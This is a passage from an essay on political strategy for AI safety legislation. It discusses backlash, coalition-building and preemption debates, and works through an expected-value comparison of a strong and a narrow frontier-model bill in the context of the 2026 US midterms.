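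The EU AI Act shows the risk of a long delay between passing a law and applying it. The Act's most expensive duties had not yet begun when the political climate changed, so companies could ask for more time. A company that has already hired compliance staff and changed its procedures gains less from repeal, and may not want its competitors to avoid the same costs. A short phase-in is therefore probably safer, especially if it ends before the next change of government.

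### Changing who is on each side

Opponents of a law rarely all want the same thing, so advocates can try to divide them. Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, identify five strategies that the climate movement has used against fossil fuel interests:

- compensating the losers
- working with existing companies
- changing public institutions
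- making inaction costly through lawsuits or bad publicity
- making low-carbon alternatives more competitive

They conclude that the best choice depends on the institutional setting. The last strategy can create an industry that gains from the change. AI has no close equivalent of a solar industry, but Anthropic's support for the Public First super PACs shows that a developer may help pay for the campaign for regulation. However, opponents can describe the resulting law as a favor to one company, and that company may withdraw its support when a rule starts to hurt it.

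Winning over bystanders before acting takes longer, but Useem and Goldstone's comparison of student movements suggests that it makes gains last. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that at least part of the movement meet people at town halls and in unions and churches. The broad opposition to the 2025 moratorium shows how useful such allies can be. But many of them were defending state authority or existing laws, so they might not support a new federal rule on frontier models.

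The last strategy is to create beneficiaries who will defend the law. After the American Civil War, growing pensions for Union veterans drew more members into their main organization, the Grand Army of the Republic, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. But benefits don't always create defenders. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, which draws on repeated surveys of the same Americans about the Affordable Care Act, argues that partisanship and distrust of government can offset a policy's effect on public support for it, and that people respond to its burdens as well as its benefits.

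Frontier safety laws are poorly suited to this strategy because nobody can point to a catastrophe that a law prevented. The laws' most visible beneficiaries would be researchers who use a public computing cluster, whistleblowers whom the law protects, and firms that sell audits. Auditors would have a strong reason to defend an audit requirement, but not necessarily to keep it strict.

### The case against holding back

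All of these strategies assume that opponents respond to the burden a law places on them, but those who mobilize early may care more about what the law could lead to. Conservatives fought modest local antidiscrimination laws partly because they expected same-sex marriage to follow. The Affordable Care Act resembled a Republican governor's plan, and Republicans still spent a decade trying to repeal it. An investor who believes that every state AI law will lead to a stricter one has reason to fight even a mild one.

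There is some evidence from New York. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who generally favors compromise, wrote *The Night Before Preemption* before the governor signed the RAISE Act. He says that people generally saw the bill and its sponsor, Alex Bores, as reasonable and moderate, but that Leading the Future attacked Bores anyway. The version the legislature had passed would still have banned the release of some models, so the industry could fairly have considered it less moderate than others did.

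Advocates who hold back also give up real gains with no guarantee of avoiding a backlash. A trade association that accepts a narrow law this year can attack it next year, and it can't commit investors who haven't yet taken an interest. A narrow law may also weaken the demand for a broader one. Some political scientists argue that Medicare and Medicaid, by insuring the elderly and many of the poor, reduced the pressure for universal health insurance in the United States. A law that only requires companies to publish safety plans could similarly persuade voters that Congress has dealt with AI.

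A visible fight can even help advocates. Leicht thought the attack on Bores had "quite plausibly guaranteed" that the RAISE Act would become law, by turning the bill into a symbol of resistance to large technology companies. This claim is hard to verify, and Governor Hochul still got the legislature to weaken the bill. But the fights over preemption brought advocates allies they would have struggled to recruit themselves.

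Fear of backlash can also do harm by making politicians timid. Patashnik points out that ignoring the risk can endanger a law's passage and survival, but timidity is the harder mistake to notice, because a politician who drops a bill never learns whether the backlash would have come.

Advocates have the strongest case for pushing hard when their opponents have already organized. Leading the Future already has wealthy donors, so advocates can no longer avoid provoking it by asking for less. A narrower bill may still keep undecided companies and legislators from siding with it.

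### What AI policy writers have advised

Besides bills, AI policy writers have debated whether to build a mass movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) advised against it. He argued that useful safety policies change too quickly for a popular movement to follow, and that broader causes, such as hostility to technology companies, would take the movement over. He also thought that opponents would dismiss genuine public support as manufactured once they learned that safety donors had paid to organize it. He believed the campaign against the moratorium had worked because senators thought the opposition was genuine. He preferred small organizations with a specific constituency, such as the youth group Encode.

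Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

Events since then support parts of both arguments. Leicht's worry about a takeover looks justified, because data centers and hostility to large technology companies dominated what winning candidates said about AI in November 2026. His fear that organizing would discredit public support looks less justified so far. Safety groups bought advertisements and a rival super PAC network spent heavily, yet demand for regulation continued to rise and Congress didn't pass preemption. That fear hasn't been fully tested, because nobody has yet built a mass movement centered on catastrophic risk.

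Leicht's other main proposal was a bargain between safety advocates and their opponents in the technology industry. In October 2025, his *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* urged both sides to agree on preemption before they lost influence within their own political coalitions. *The Devil You Know* endorsed a federal preemption proposal by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Leicht complained that some people on each side thought they didn't need a deal, because some safety advocates were waiting for the industry's allies to fail and some of those allies believed they had all the leverage.

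Fourteen months later, the industry's allies look more mistaken, because they didn't get preemption. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would originally have overridden some state laws, but Trahan's December revision would let states keep stronger ones. Safety advocates who waited are in a better position than in 2025, but they were lucky, because they couldn't have counted on such a large Democratic victory. They still have no federal law, and if none passes in 2027, a deal in 2025 may look better.

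### A worked decision

Suppose a group has enough staff to promote only one of two bills. The strong bill would let the government block dangerous models, and the narrow bill would only require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The numbers below are invented, and a law that the legislature later repeals counts as zero.

| | Strong bill | Narrow bill |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it lasts | 100 | 40 |
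| Chance of passing | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of provoking lasting opposition | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of repeal if there is lasting opposition | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of repeal if there isn't | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving once passed | 72% | 81% |
| Expected value | 28.8 | 22.7 |

The strong bill's chance of repeal is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%, so its chance of surviving is 72%. Its expected value is 0.40 × 0.72 × 100 = 28.8. The same calculation for the narrow bill gives 0.70 × 0.81 × 40 = 22.7. Based on these estimates, the group should choose the strong bill, even though it is twice as likely to provoke lasting opposition. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

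| Changed estimate | Strong bill | Narrow bill | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bill is certain to provoke lasting opposition | 24.0 | 22.7 | Strong |
| Strong bill has a 30% chance of passing | 21.6 | 22.7 | Narrow |
| Narrow law is worth 55, not 40 | 28.8 | 31.2 | Narrow |
| Lasting opposition also costs the group 25 points on its other bills | 13.8 | 15.2 | Narrow |

Even if opposition is certain, the strong bill is still the better choice as long as the opposition affects only this law. The chance of repeal after lasting opposition would have to rise from 40 percent to about 80 percent to make the narrow bill better. But the narrow bill becomes better if the strong bill's chance of passing falls by a fairly small amount, or if the narrow law would do a little more than half as much good as the strong one.

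The last row matters most for AI, because a super PAC formed in response to one bill can attack many others. It can form even if the bill fails, so the calculation subtracts the damage from opposition whether or not the bill passes. The narrow bill becomes the better choice once lasting opposition does more than about 20 points of damage to the group's other bills, or half the value of a narrow law. But the calculation should include only damage from opposition that the bill creates. If the super PAC already exists and would spend the same amount anyway, the damage to subtract is zero, and the strong bill is better again.

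Advocates can also try more than once. If the strong bill fails and the narrow bill is still available on the same terms the next year, starting with the strong one is worth 28.8 + 0.60 × 22.7 = 42.4. California followed roughly this path with SB 1047 and SB 53. The estimate is optimistic, because the first fight may leave behind opponents who make the second harder. A group that starts with the narrow bill can also try to strengthen it later, unless passing it has removed the demand for more.

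### After November 2026

Since the midterms, supporters of regulation have had to worry about overreach as well as defeat. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) said Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought it might also consider a moratorium on data centers or strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

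Others disagree about whether Congress is more likely to regulate too little or too much. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026), who runs the research institute Data & Society, sees Congress's habit of giving in to the technology industry as a major threat to regulation. Haven expects companies to use their money and access to win Democrats back. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, worries about heavy-handed rules and argues that the threat of a presidential veto gives Congress a reason to pass a light-touch law.

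The veto makes overreach in 2027 less likely, since any law will need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override him. Supporters also have less reason to make concessions before negotiations begin, because they will probably have to make some during them. Republican votes could also help the law last. Patashnik recommends co-opting partisan opponents and balancing a party's base against its marginal supporters. Both would be harder if Democrats passed a law on party lines after winning the presidency, when public demand for regulation might also fall.

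The main argument against waiting is that time is short. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted early in the year that the best chance for federal legislation would come just after the midterms and end when the presidential primaries began, probably in late 2027. He warned that Congress might pass something mainly to look as if it was acting, and that safety advocates who supported it would confirm a reputation for favoring any regulation at all. He proposes connecting frontier safety to problems voters already care about, for example by testing chatbots for deceptive behavior to protect children, instead of using age checks.

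Covering more subjects in a law would give more people a reason to defend it, but each added subject may also give someone new a reason to oppose it. Testing and incident reporting requirements for frontier developers would affect few voters directly, but strict liability might lead companies to withdraw products that people use every day. Politicians could then campaign on the loss, much as Jacobs and Weaver describe. The industry's super PACs have so far had few voters to mobilize against AI safety laws, and a strict liability law could give them more.
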